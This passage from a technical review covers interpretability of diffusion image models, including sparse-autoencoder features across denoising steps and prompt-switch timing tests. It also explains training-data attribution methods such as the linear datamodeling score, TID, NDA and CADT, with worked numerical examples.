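A fixed-noise comparison can show that the word "technician" changed a portrait, but not how the network produced the change. Researchers first looked inside image generators by studying GANs, which turn a random latent code into a picture in one pass. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues matched single units to objects by checking where in the picture each unit was active, and then switched groups of units off. In a GAN trained on conference rooms, switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people. Switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Two later papers, *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020) and *GANSpace* (2020), describe ways to find directions in the latent code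 that change one recognisable property of the picture, such as hair colour or lighting.

A GAN's code describes the whole picture at once, whereas each denoising step in a diffusion model has its own latent space (*Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space*, 2024). Knowing the starting noise doesn't show when the network added a given feature. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) collected the activations of the network's narrowest layer at every step and found directions in them that change pose, age or a smile. These activations don't fully specify the picture. When the researchers swapped them between two portraits and kept the sampling noise the same, the apparent gender changed but the backgrounds didn't.

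### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each position in the picture, a layer's activation is a list of numbers, 1,280 of them in the Stable Diffusion layers discussed below. Single numbers rarely correspond to anything recognisable. One proposed reason, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept its own combination of numbers.

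A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few learned features. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

$$h = \text{TopK}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b))\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a code $h$, which has one number for each feature. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation:

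$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

Suppose the activation is (3, 4), $b$ is zero, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions, it gives the features strengths of 3, 4 and 5. With $k = 1$, only the third remains, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds the activation exactly. The second feature alone would leave a squared error of 9. An extra feature can therefore shorten the description, which is why dictionaries often have several times as many features as the activation has dimensions.

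An analyst guesses what a feature stands for by looking at the pictures in which it is most active. The analyst tests the feature's effect by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation during generation and checking how the picture changes.

A sparse autoencoder's quality is often measured by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt versions capture. A high value doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two image models. One had an explained variance of 0.9997 but used only 1.5% of its features. Only 0.5% of the features they sampled were active in at least 64 different images, which would have left an analyst almost nothing to interpret.

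### Dictionaries for many steps

The simplest way to study a denoising trajectory is to train a separate dictionary of features for each step, so that each dictionary can adapt to the activations at its own noise level. But feature 12 at the first step has no connection to feature 12 at the twentieth, so the analyst has to match features between dictionaries afterwards.

Using one dictionary for all steps avoids the matching. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (*One-Step is Enough*, 2024) trained dictionaries on SDXL Turbo, a fast text-to-image model, while it generated pictures in one step. They then applied the same dictionaries to its four-step version and to the slower SDXL model with 20 steps. The explained variance stayed high in both cases, and after the first few steps, neighbouring steps had very similar codes. However, a shared feature has the same direction at every step, so it can't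 describe something that the network represents differently early and late.

The third design tells the autoencoder which step it is processing. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, rescale and shift the activation before encoding it, by amounts that depend on the step $t$:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \cdot (1 + \text{scale}_t) + \text{shift}_t$$

Huang and colleagues tested this on PixArt, a diffusion transformer, which is a diffusion model built from the same kind of network as most language models. On new data, their autoencoder did slightly better than an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The squared error fell from 0.0123 to 0.0102, and the cosine similarity between original and rebuilt activations rose from 0.935 to 0.944, or from 0.962 to 0.964 when both autoencoders trained on a random sixteenth of the positions. They also saw the features change abruptly at the step when contours formed.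 However, their training loss penalises differences between neighbouring steps, which could blur the timing of other changes.

The fourth design concatenates the activations from all recorded steps into one vector and trains a single autoencoder on the result. Each feature then has a direction for every step, so it describes a pattern across all of them.

### Layout and style in Stable Diffusion 1.4

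In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) used separate dictionaries to study Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps. Its denoising network, a U-Net, compresses the picture and then expands it. They recorded what three of the blocks that combine the picture with the prompt added to the activations: the block at the narrowest point, one just before it and one just after. They trained the dictionaries on 200,000 prompts, with 5,120 features per dictionary and 10 or 20 of them active at each position. With 20 active, the dictionary for the narrowest block explained 63% of the variance at the first step and 57% at the other two.

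The researchers named the features by generating pictures from 40,000 other prompts and having image-recognition software outline the objects. A feature received an object's name if the area where it was active matched the object's outline closely enough. Many features therefore have several names, such as "grass", "lawn" and "golf course".

They used these names to predict where objects would appear. For each position, they took the most active features and compared the meanings of those features' names with each noun in the prompt. The positions that closely matched a noun formed the predicted outline of that object. They scored the outline by intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and actual outlines share divided by the total area they cover together.

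At the first step, the score was about 0.26 for the narrowest block. If two outlines of equal size had this score, each would overlap the other on about 41% of its area. The prediction is rough, but the network's output at that point shows nothing recognisable. By the middle step the score had nearly levelled off, and later changes were mostly refinements. For one church, the outline at the last step left out the doors and windows, probably because more specific features had come to represent those parts.

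The sampler was deterministic, so the prompt and starting noise already determined the layout. The new finding is that an analyst can read some of that layout from the network's activations during the first step. The score of 0.26 is hard to judge without knowing what a simple guess would score, since always predicting the middle of the picture would also overlap with many objects. Software also produced the "actual" outlines, and Tinaz and colleagues thought the predictions from the last step were often better than those outlines.

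The researchers then altered the features in the narrowest block during either the first 40%, the next 40% or the last 20% of the generation process. In one test, they tried to confine an object to a chosen quarter of the picture by adding its features there and subtracting them elsewhere. They did this with ten kinds of object, including dogs, books and bananas. In the other test, they added a feature across the whole picture to make images from 1,000 prompts look like cartoons, beaches or paintings. They counted a style edit as successful if the change brought the picture closer to the target, as measured by CLIP.

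| Steps altered | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Average rise in CLIP similarity | Overall change to the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look. Chance for the first test is 25%. Early changes moved objects, and those meant to change the style mostly rearranged the scene. In the middle stage, adding book features to the corner of one picture turned a teacup there into a book and left the original large book in place. Late changes affected little more than texture. This order agrees with the critical windows in other image models, where large-scale content also settles first.

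A layout can be readable before it is settled. The layout was partly readable at the first step, but interventions during the early stage could still move an object 80% of the time.

The comparison between stages has some weaknesses. The layout test used a strength setting of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late stage, so part of the drop from 80% to 35% may come from weaker edits. Stronger edits might not have helped, since the middle-stage edits already distorted the pictures. The success rate for style counts any rise, however small, so the average rise is more informative. It was about three times as large in the middle stage as in the other two.

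Separate dictionaries cause another problem. The researchers chose the style features at the middle step and then looked for features with similar names at the other steps. If the feature they found at the first step didn't represent a cartoon style, adding it would fail to produce that style even if the image's style could already be changed at that step.

Some information also bypassed the interventions. A U-Net has skip connections, which carry activations around the narrowest block, and classifier-free guidance runs the network a second time without the prompt. Tinaz and colleagues think this is why the early layout edits had to be so strong. In SDXL, Surkov and colleagues added the feature in the run with the prompt and subtracted it in the run without, because adding it to both made the effects partly cancel.

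### Training on what changes

A dictionary for whole trajectories removes the need to match features, but neighbouring steps are so similar that much of each activation merely repeats the previous one. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, remove the repeated part before training. They predict each activation $a_i$ from the previous one with a linear formula, and keep only the residual, the part that the prediction misses:

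$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The autoencoder then trains on the first activation followed by all the residuals.

A single number might have the values 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 at five steps. The simplest prediction is that each value equals the previous one. With that prediction, the data become a starting value of 1 and residuals of 0, 2, 0 and 0. Adding the residuals to the starting value in order recovers the original values, so no information is lost. But the change, which affects three of the original values, appears in only one residual.

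This affects what the autoencoder learns because it changes the penalty for each mistake. If the autoencoder misses the jump and rebuilds the values as 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, the squared error is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 on the original values and 4 on the residuals. If the jump had come at the last step, both errors would be 4. Training on the original values therefore gives more weight to early changes, because they persist for longer, while training on residuals weights early and late changes equally.

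A feature learned from residuals can be converted back into a time course. If $u_i$ is its direction at step $i$, its full effect $\phi_i$ on the activations is

$$\phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i$$

In the example, a feature with the values 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 over five steps becomes 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, so it remains at 2 from the third step onward.

Yeung and colleagues applied this to the narrowest block of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They recorded six snapshots, ten steps apart, which gives five transitions. The block divides each picture into an 8 by 8 grid, so 50,000 pictures provided 3.2 million trajectories. The dictionary had 3,840 features, with an average of 50 active per trajectory. Linear predictions fitted to the data explained 67% of the variance after the first snapshot, compared with 57% for predictions that assumed no change.

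They compared the result with an autoencoder of the same size trained on the original trajectories. Of the features learned from residuals, 64% had at least three-fifths of their change at a single transition, compared with 4% of those learned from the original trajectories. This measure of change uses the same linear predictions as the training, which favours the new method. When change was measured as the simple difference between neighbouring snapshots, the figures were 59% and 37%. By this measure, 79% of the features from the original trajectories changed most at the first transition, as would be expected from the earlier argument, compared with 45% of those from residuals.

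The residual autoencoder's drawback is that it reconstructs the activations less accurately, explaining 0.47 of their variance compared with 0.58 for the other autoencoder. It explained more of the variance in the residuals themselves, 0.31 compared with 0.18. Its reconstruction of the activations is less accurate partly because an error at one transition carries forward to every later step. When the researchers supplied the true activation from the previous snapshot each time, the residual autoencoder did slightly better than the other one, at 0.76 compared with 0.72, though the linear prediction alone reached 0.67 in that test.

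### The prompt-switch test

Yeung and colleagues tested whether the features show when something happened by switching prompts at known points during generation. They took 290 pairs of prompts from a benchmark by Surkov and colleagues. The prompts in each pair differed in one respect, such as a cat and a tiger. For each pair, they generated one picture from the first prompt alone, then four more from the same starting noise, switching to the second prompt after about a fifth, two-fifths, three-fifths or four-fifths of the steps. This gave 1,160 switched pictures.

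For each one, they subtracted the unswitched picture's code from the switched picture's code and averaged the difference over the object. A simple classifier then predicted from this difference which of the four times was correct. It was right 45% of the time with the residual autoencoder and 31% with the one trained on the original trajectories, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Earlier switches change the picture more, so the size of the difference partly indicates when the switch happened. A classifier that saw only the size was 37% accurate for the residual autoencoder and 41% for the other. With the other autoencoder's full code, accuracy was only 31%, so the classifier evidently made poor use of the code. When the researchers rescaled all the differences to the same size, accuracy rose to 54% for the residual autoencoder and fell to 27% for the other. The pattern of changed features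 therefore contains information about when the switch happened only for the residual autoencoder. With the activations themselves, rescaled in the same way, accuracy was 60%.

The time can also be read without a classifier. The analyst takes the five features whose codes changed most and adds up their time profiles, weighting each by the size of its change:

$$E_i = \sum_{k} |\Delta h_k|\,\rho_{k,i}$$

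Here $\Delta h_k$ is the change in feature $k$'s code, and $\rho_{k,i}$ is how much of that feature's effect enters at transition $i$. The estimated onset is the first transition where $E_i$ reaches half its maximum. Suppose one feature changes by 4 and its effect enters at the second transition, while another changes by 1 and its effect enters at the fourth. $E_i$ is then a quarter as large at the fourth transition as at the second, so the estimated onset is the second.

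This rule gave the right onset in 60% of cases with the residual autoencoder and 25% with the other autoencoder, for which it nearly always gave the first transition. As a check, Yeung and colleagues used the second prompt from the beginning, and the rule correctly gave the first transition for 260 of the 290 pictures.

The 60% depends on how the features are chosen and read. Taking the highest point of $E_i$ instead of the half-maximum gave 54%. The analysis the researchers had specified in advance used the five features most useful to the classifier, weighted by their contribution to its answer. It gave only 36%, still above the 25% for the other autoencoder. The features contain information about timing, but 60% probably overestimates how well this would work on new data.

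Yeung and colleagues also compared other designs with a similar number of active features:

| | Residual trajectories | Original trajectories | Separate dictionaries, trained on residuals | Shared dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature covers all steps | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Its direction can vary between steps | yes | yes | no | no |
| Switch time found, all features | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
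| Switch time found, five features | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Explained variance, activations | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Explained variance, residuals | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Separate dictionaries did best at finding the switch when the classifier could use all the features. Each of their features belongs to one step, so knowing which ones changed is enough to tell when the switch happened. With five features, the difference between separate dictionaries and the residual autoencoder was within the margin of error. An analyst who only wants to know when a change happened could use separate dictionaries. The residual autoencoder is more useful for following one feature from the step where it first appears to the finished picture.

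The residual autoencoder's advantage also depended on dictionary size. With 1,920 features, it found the switch 51% of the time, compared with 32% for the autoencoder trained on the original trajectories. With 15,360 features, the rates were 35% and 33%, a difference that could be due to chance. Using a larger dictionary to get more specific features may make it harder to tell when the switch happens.

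### Diffusion transformers and language models

The method needs only a series of activations, so it isn't limited to U-Nets. Yeung and colleagues also tried it on the diffusion transformer DiT-XL/2. They switched the requested class at one of three times, so guessing would be right a third of the time. With five features, the classifier correctly identified when the switch happened in 62% of cases, compared with 54% for a dictionary modelled on TIDE. With all features, the figures were 80% and 51%.

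On this model, however, the size of the change was a better clue than the features. It gave the right time in about 85% of cases for the residual autoencoder and 90% for the other. With five features and the size removed, the two designs did about equally well. The experiment shows that the method works on a transformer, but it is weaker evidence than the Stable Diffusion test that the features themselves record the timing.

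Similar ideas exist for language models, with tokens in place of denoising steps. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve a fifth of the features for high-level content and add a loss term that encourages these features' activations to stay similar between neighbouring tokens. In tests on two small models, these features reflected a text's topic better than the features of ordinary sparse autoencoders, which often respond to single words or punctuation. The method still gives each token its own code instead of producing one code for the whole text.

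### What a feature's timing leaves open

A feature can be active at a clear stage of denoising without having a clear meaning. Yeung and colleagues selected eight late features by a fixed rule and looked at the six pictures that activated each one most. For one feature, all six showed necklaces on display busts, but for the other seven, the pictures had no object in common. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active only at a corner or edge of the picture, regardless of its content. They suspect that the autoencoder uses these to reduce its error when it can't find enough meaningful features.

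Five features help to show when a switch happened. Yeung and colleagues tried to use them to predict whether an edit had changed an object, a colour, the background or one of six other things, but the average AUC was 0.51, barely above chance. An analyst could therefore learn from the features that something changed between the second and third snapshots, but would still have to look at the pictures to find out what.

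Timing also does not prove cause. In the prompt-switch test, the new prompt caused the change, and the features reflected it. They may have helped to produce the tiger, or they may only have accompanied other activity that did. Yeung and colleagues also steered pictures towards the second prompt by adding the difference between two codes to the activations. At the same level of distortion, the residual autoencoder did about as well as the other designs. Its lead over adding the difference in activations directly, without a dictionary, was within the margin of error.

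A more direct test would keep the sampling noise fixed and alter one feature only at the transition where it is supposed to become active. If the feature matters then, the same alteration should have less effect at transitions where it isn't active.

Even a feature with an obvious meaning can have unexpected effects. Xu and colleagues chose features by comparing a phrase such as "red dress" with the image patches that activated each feature most, then added the chosen feature to the dress. This often worked. With the best dictionaries, one feature produced up to 86% of the improvement they got from the full difference in activations between two pictures, though this figure is somewhat inflated because they picked the best strength for each picture afterwards. In one example, doubling the strength made the dress no redder by their measure but nearly doubled the changes outside it. Finding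 such side effects requires an intervention, because the patches that activate a feature only show what the network responds to.

The evidence on timing is also narrow. Yeung and colleagues studied one layer of each model, with one sampling schedule and one training run per design. In Stable Diffusion, each of the block's 64 positions covers 64 by 64 pixels, so small objects may share a position with their surroundings. Snapshots ten steps apart can't show whether a change took one step or nine. The linear predictions also miss anything that depends nonlinearly on the previous step, so the autoencoder encodes it as new information.

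Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, both released in 2022. Many newer image models are transformers without a U-Net's skip connections, so interventions on them may be easier to interpret. But some generate a picture in four steps or fewer, which leaves at most three transitions between steps to examine.

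## Tracing an output to training data and model architecture

A network learns its features from its training data, so an explanation of a generated picture can also trace it back to the training images. Training-data attribution tries to identify the training examples whose absence would have changed a given output or its probability. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and compare the results. Checking every example in a set of 50,000 images this way would require training 50,000 more models, so most methods estimate the effect instead.

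### Choosing a quantity to trace

For a classifier, the quantity to trace is usually the loss on a test image, which compares the model's prediction with the correct label. A generated image has no correct label. A language model at least gives the log-probability of a text it wrote, but a diffusion model doesn't directly report the probability of a picture. Many methods therefore use the denoising loss, which measures how well the model can remove noise from the finished picture $x$:

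$$L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\bigl\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\bigl(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2$$

The loss varies with the noise level $t$ and the noise draw $\epsilon$, so it has to be averaged over both. In *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) averaged it over 1,000 noise levels with three draws at each, which takes 3,000 runs of the network per picture.

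Once there is a single number $V$ to explain, gradients can give a rough estimate of what removing training example $i$ would do to it. Up to sign and scale, the estimate is

$$I_i = g_V^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the example's training loss with respect to the model's weights, $H$ contains the second derivatives of the total training loss, and $g_V$ is the gradient of $V$. The product $H^{-1} g_i$ approximates how the weights would shift without the example, and $g_V$ converts that shift into a change in $V$. The approximation is only good for small shifts.

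### The linear datamodeling score

To check such estimates, researchers retrain the model on parts of the training set. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023 along with an attribution method called TRAK. It takes five steps:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training set, for example half of the images each time.
2. Train a model on each subset $S_m$ and measure its output $F(S_m)$ for the picture in question, such as the denoising loss.
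3. Predict the same output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset: $g(S_m) = \sum_{i \in S_m} \tau_i$.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the measured outputs.
5. Average the result over many pictures.

Suppose a model has four training images. A and B are nearly identical photographs of one ginger cat, C shows a different ginger cat, and D shows a car. For a generated picture of a ginger cat, an attribution method gives A, B, C and D scores of 5, 4, 2 and 0. We then retrain the model on each of the six possible pairs of images and measure how well it denoises the generated picture, on an invented scale where higher is better.

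| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured output | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 9 | 1 | 52 | 3 |
| A, C | 7 | 2 | 70 | 1 |
| B, C | 6 | 3 | 68 | 2 |
| A, D | 5 | 4 | 50 | 4 |
| B, D | 4 | 5 | 48 | 5 |
| C, D | 2 | 6 | 20 | 6 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so

$$\text{LDS} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{6 \times (6^2 - 1)} = 0.83$$

The method scores lower on the first subset because A and B are each useful, but having both is hardly better than having one, and a sum can't express that. *Daunce* (2025) makes explicit that the score's definition assumes influences add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) shows that predicting the outcome for a whole subset directly can preserve joint effects that the sum loses.

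Training is random because the starting weights and the order of the images vary, so two models trained on the same subset will differ. The LDS should use the expected output over this randomness, but in practice researchers average a few runs. If training noise causes as much variation as the choice of subset, even a perfect attribution method would reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{1/2} = 0.71$ with one model per subset, and $\sqrt{3/4} = 0.87$ with three. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for the Pearson correlation, where the noise appears as a separate term. Converting the corrected value to a Spearman correlation requires assuming that the data are jointly Gaussian.

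With 64 subsets, the correlation for a single picture has a standard error of about 0.13, so the score is more useful for comparing methods over many pictures than for checking one attribution. According to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), such measures typically need hundreds or thousands of retrained models, which is too much computation for routine tuning.

### Score discrepancy

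The denoising loss can miss changes that affect the picture. Suppose the noise in some pixel is 0.5, and one model predicts 0.4 while another predicts 0.6. Both have a squared error of 0.01, but they would push the pixel in different directions. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, therefore compare the predictions themselves. Their method, TID, uses the score, which in diffusion research means the direction in which a noisy image would become more probable. A network that predicts noise also provides the score, because the two differ only by a factor that depends on the noise level. The influence of training image $z_i$ on a generated picture $\hat{x}$ is

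$$\tau_i = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,n}\,\bigl\lVert s_\theta(\hat{x}_{\sigma,n}) - s_{\theta \setminus i}(\hat{x}_{\sigma,n})\bigr\rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{\sigma,n}$ is the picture with noise $n$ added at level $\sigma$, and $\theta \setminus i$ are the weights of a model trained without $z_i$.

To avoid retraining, TID assumes that removing one image changes the weights only slightly, and estimates the change with one step of Newton's method. This gives, apart from a weight for the noise level,

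$$\tau_i \approx \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,n}\,\bigl\langle g(\hat{x}),\; G^{-1} g(z_i)\bigr\rangle^2$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the network's summed output with respect to its weights, and $G$ describes how these gradients vary across the training set. A training image gets a high value if the network's output for it depends on the weights in a similar way to the output for the generated image. Because the product is squared, the value doesn't show whether the training image made the generated image more or less likely.

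The working version also rescales the gradients and leaves out some of the derivation's terms. The justification is empirical. On CIFAR-10, keeping the original gradient sizes lowered accuracy by 6.2%, using different noise for the two images lowered it by 9.2%, and replacing the network's output with the denoising loss lowered it by 9.3%.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small network, TIDE, to reproduce TID's rankings from the diffusion model's own activations. TIDE gives each image a list of 768 numbers and estimates influence from the similarity between two images' lists. Its rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 to 0.89 with TID's.

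To test the methods, they generated 20 pictures for each of six random seeds, removed every training image that ranked in the top 2% for any of the pictures, and retrained the model on the rest. They then generated the pictures again from the same starting noise. The table shows the average AUC, the probability that a picture changes more after these removals than after random ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | MS-COCO (captioned photographs) |
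|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| DINO similarity | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| D-TRAK, based on gradients | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DAS, based on gradients | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| MUCS, which makes the model unlearn the picture | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| TID | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| TIDE | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

TID did best on two of the three datasets, and its difference from MUCS on CIFAR-10 is small compared with the variation between seeds. Retraining added little noise. After retraining without a random third of the training set, the regenerated pictures were only 2 to 3% less similar to the originals, although reusing the training seed probably helped keep them similar.

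The test shows that the removed images mattered as a group. Each retraining removed 21 to 33% of the training set, so a picture may have changed because of images chosen for one of the other 19 pictures. CLIP and DINO often chose the same images for several pictures, so they removed fewer in total. On ArtBench, CLIP removed 21% and TID removed 29%, which may account for part of the difference in their results.

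TIDE's main advantage is speed. TID has to recompute gradients for the whole training set each time it attributes a batch of pictures, because storing them for CIFAR-10 would take about a petabyte. Recomputing them takes 1.6 million passes through the network. A calculation of similar size took 1.7 hours on one H100 processor, which suggests that TID needs at least five minutes per picture in batches of 20. TIDE takes 4 to 10 hours to prepare, but then attributes each picture in milliseconds. That is four to five orders of magnitude faster than TID, and faster than generating the picture. Each TIDE network works only for the diffusion model and dataset it was trained on.

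### Similarity and influence

For a generated picture of a skateboarder, every method in the table ranked skateboarding photographs highest, but removing the images that CLIP and DINO chose had less effect by most measures. Top matches that look convincing are therefore weak evidence of influence. Liu and colleagues also caution that attribution scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation.

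The result depends partly on how change is measured. On MS-COCO, with CLIP used to measure how much the pictures had changed, the removals based on CLIP and DINO scored 0.80 and 0.81, slightly higher than TID's 0.79. TID did clearly better on the other three measures.

Similarity can do better if it follows the way diffusion models work. The method of Zhao and colleagues, called NDA, needs neither gradients nor access to the model. It adds noise to the generated picture, cuts out a patch $p$ around each pixel, and compares it with patches from the training images. A training patch $u$ gets the weight

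$$w(u) = \frac{\exp\bigl(-\lVert p - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,u\rVert^2 / 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\bigr)}{\sum_v \exp\bigl(-\lVert p - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,v\rVert^2 / 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\bigr)}$$

If there are only two training patches, at squared distances of 1 and 3, and the noise variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. For each patch of the picture, the method adds up the 100 largest weights from each training image. It then combines the results across the picture and five noise levels.

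Zhao and colleagues calculated the LDS from 64 half-size subsets with three models each. CIFAR-2 consists of 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and horses, and the CelebA set has 5,000 photographs of faces. The figures are for generated pictures:

| Method | Needs the model | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | no | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| NDA | no | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
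| TRAK | yes | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| D-TRAK | yes | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

NDA comes fairly close to D-TRAK, but all the correlations are low. Noise in the retrained models probably reduces them, though even the best method here predicts little about how an individual picture would change with a different training set. Tuning NDA also required retrained models, because the researchers chose its patch sizes and other settings by their LDS on real images.

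In a removal test, researchers deleted the 1,000 training images that each method ranked highest for a picture. The median pixel distance between the original and regenerated CelebA pictures was 14.4 for NDA, 13.2 for D-TRAK and 10.3 for CLIP similarity. D-TRAK did slightly better than NDA when the change was measured with CLIP. NDA may have an advantage on the pixel measure because it also chooses images by pixel distance.

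For a given picture and training set, NDA gives the same attribution whichever model made the picture. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a principled guess and compare it to a person recognising which photographs a picture resembles. The method can help an artist who has no access to a company's model, but it can't show what that model learned from the artist's work.

### How an output responds, step by step

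Two training images can have the same total influence at different times. If one contributes 3, 1 and 0 at three stages of denoising and another contributes 0, 1 and 3, a single score gives both of them 4. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, keep the whole sequence, which they call a response trajectory. Their method, CADT, deals with one factor at a time, such as the colour of a red triangle:

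1. Add noise to the image to reach a chosen noise level.
2. Run the network on this noisy image twice, once with the original condition ("red triangle") and once with only the chosen factor changed ("blue triangle").
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The noisy image is the same in both runs, as in a fixed-noise counterfactual, so the difference comes from the changed factor.
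4. Repeat this at other noise levels and with other noise draws.
5. Record the strength of the difference at each level and the direction in which it changes between levels.

If $H$ stands for the activations, $y$ for the original condition and $y'$ for the changed one, the response $R_j$ at noise level $t_j$ and its rate of change $V_j$ are

$$R_j = H(x_{t_j}, t_j, y) - H(x_{t_j}, t_j, y'), \qquad V_j = \frac{R_{j+1} - R_j}{u_{j+1} - u_j}$$

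where $u_j$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. CADT gives less weight to changes that vary between noise draws. It calculates a trajectory for the generated picture and for every training image, then ranks the training images by how well their trajectories match, discounting patterns that are common across the training set.

The main tests measured precision, the share of the top-ranked training images that had the requested factor:

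| Factor | Images counted | CADT | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a red triangle | top 10 | 92% | 37% |
| Group of animals or plants, CIFAR-100 | top 5 | 51% | 45% |
| Exact class, CIFAR-100 | top 5 | 22% | 19% |
| Style, from five art styles | top 10 | 100% | 95% |
| Cat or dog in a painting, five styles | top 10 | 15% | 3% |

In the first test, the training data included blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, but no red triangles. D-TRAK found images of the right colour almost every time but the right shape only 1% of the time, whereas CADT reached at least 92% for both. For the CIFAR-100 groups, adding the direction of change to response strength raised precision from 14% to 32%, before further refinements.

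CADT ranks training images for a specified factor, while the other methods in these comparisons rank them for the picture as a whole, so some advantage is expected. Its ranking formula is also not always the best. In a test that traced pictures to animal photographs mislabelled as plants, a simple cosine similarity between the trajectories CADT uses reached a top-10 precision of 51%, compared with 38% for CADT's own formula and 34% for D-TRAK.

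A larger problem is that precision doesn't measure influence. A classifier that picked out triangles would get a perfect score for shape without tracing the output to any training data. Zhang and colleagues say they avoided the LDS because it can miss the influence of common factors. If half the training set shows triangles, a random subset still has plenty of them, so the output of a model trained on that subset barely changes. This objection to the LDS is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether the training examples a method picks out influenced the output.

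Some retraining experiments used two art styles. In the first, removing all the images in one style raised the denoising error more for that style than for the other, compared with removing the same number of images at random. That confirms that the data matter, but it doesn't test CADT's rankings. In another, removing CADT's highest-ranked images shifted the retrained models further and more consistently than random removal did. This experiment compared the models, so it doesn't show whether particular pictures changed as predicted.

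The clearest evidence that a single score loses information comes from 12 pairs of butterfly photographs. Another attribution method had given the two photographs in each pair nearly equal scores. The median distance between their response patterns was 0.66, compared with 0.45 for the same photograph with different noise. The patterns differed more than noise alone would explain, but so would those of most pairs of distinct photographs, probably, and the test doesn't show that the difference affects what the model generates.

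### Why an ideal denoiser would only copy

One can also try to calculate a model's outputs from its training data, instead of estimating influence in a trained model. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) do this for simple image generators in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. NDA's patch weights come from their theory.

The theory begins with the ideal denoiser, which makes the best possible guess of the clean image behind a noisy one. With a finite training set, that guess is a weighted average of the training images:

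$$\hat{x}_0 = \sum_i w(z_i)\, z_i$$

The weights follow NDA's formula, with whole images in place of patches. When the noise is high, many images have similar weights and the guess is blurry. Each denoising step moves the picture towards the guess and reduces the noise. As the picture gets closer to one training image, that image's weight grows, which pulls the picture closer still. With the squared distances of 1 and 3 from the earlier example, reducing the noise variance from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the larger weight from 0.88 to 0.99995. The picture ends as an exact copy of a training image, which is the collapse that Biroli and colleagues studied.

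A model can therefore produce new images only because its network fails to learn the ideal denoiser. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this failure to two properties of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image:

- Locality means that the network's prediction for a pixel depends only on a limited neighbourhood around it.
- Translation symmetry, or equivariance, means that shifting the input shifts the prediction by the same amount.

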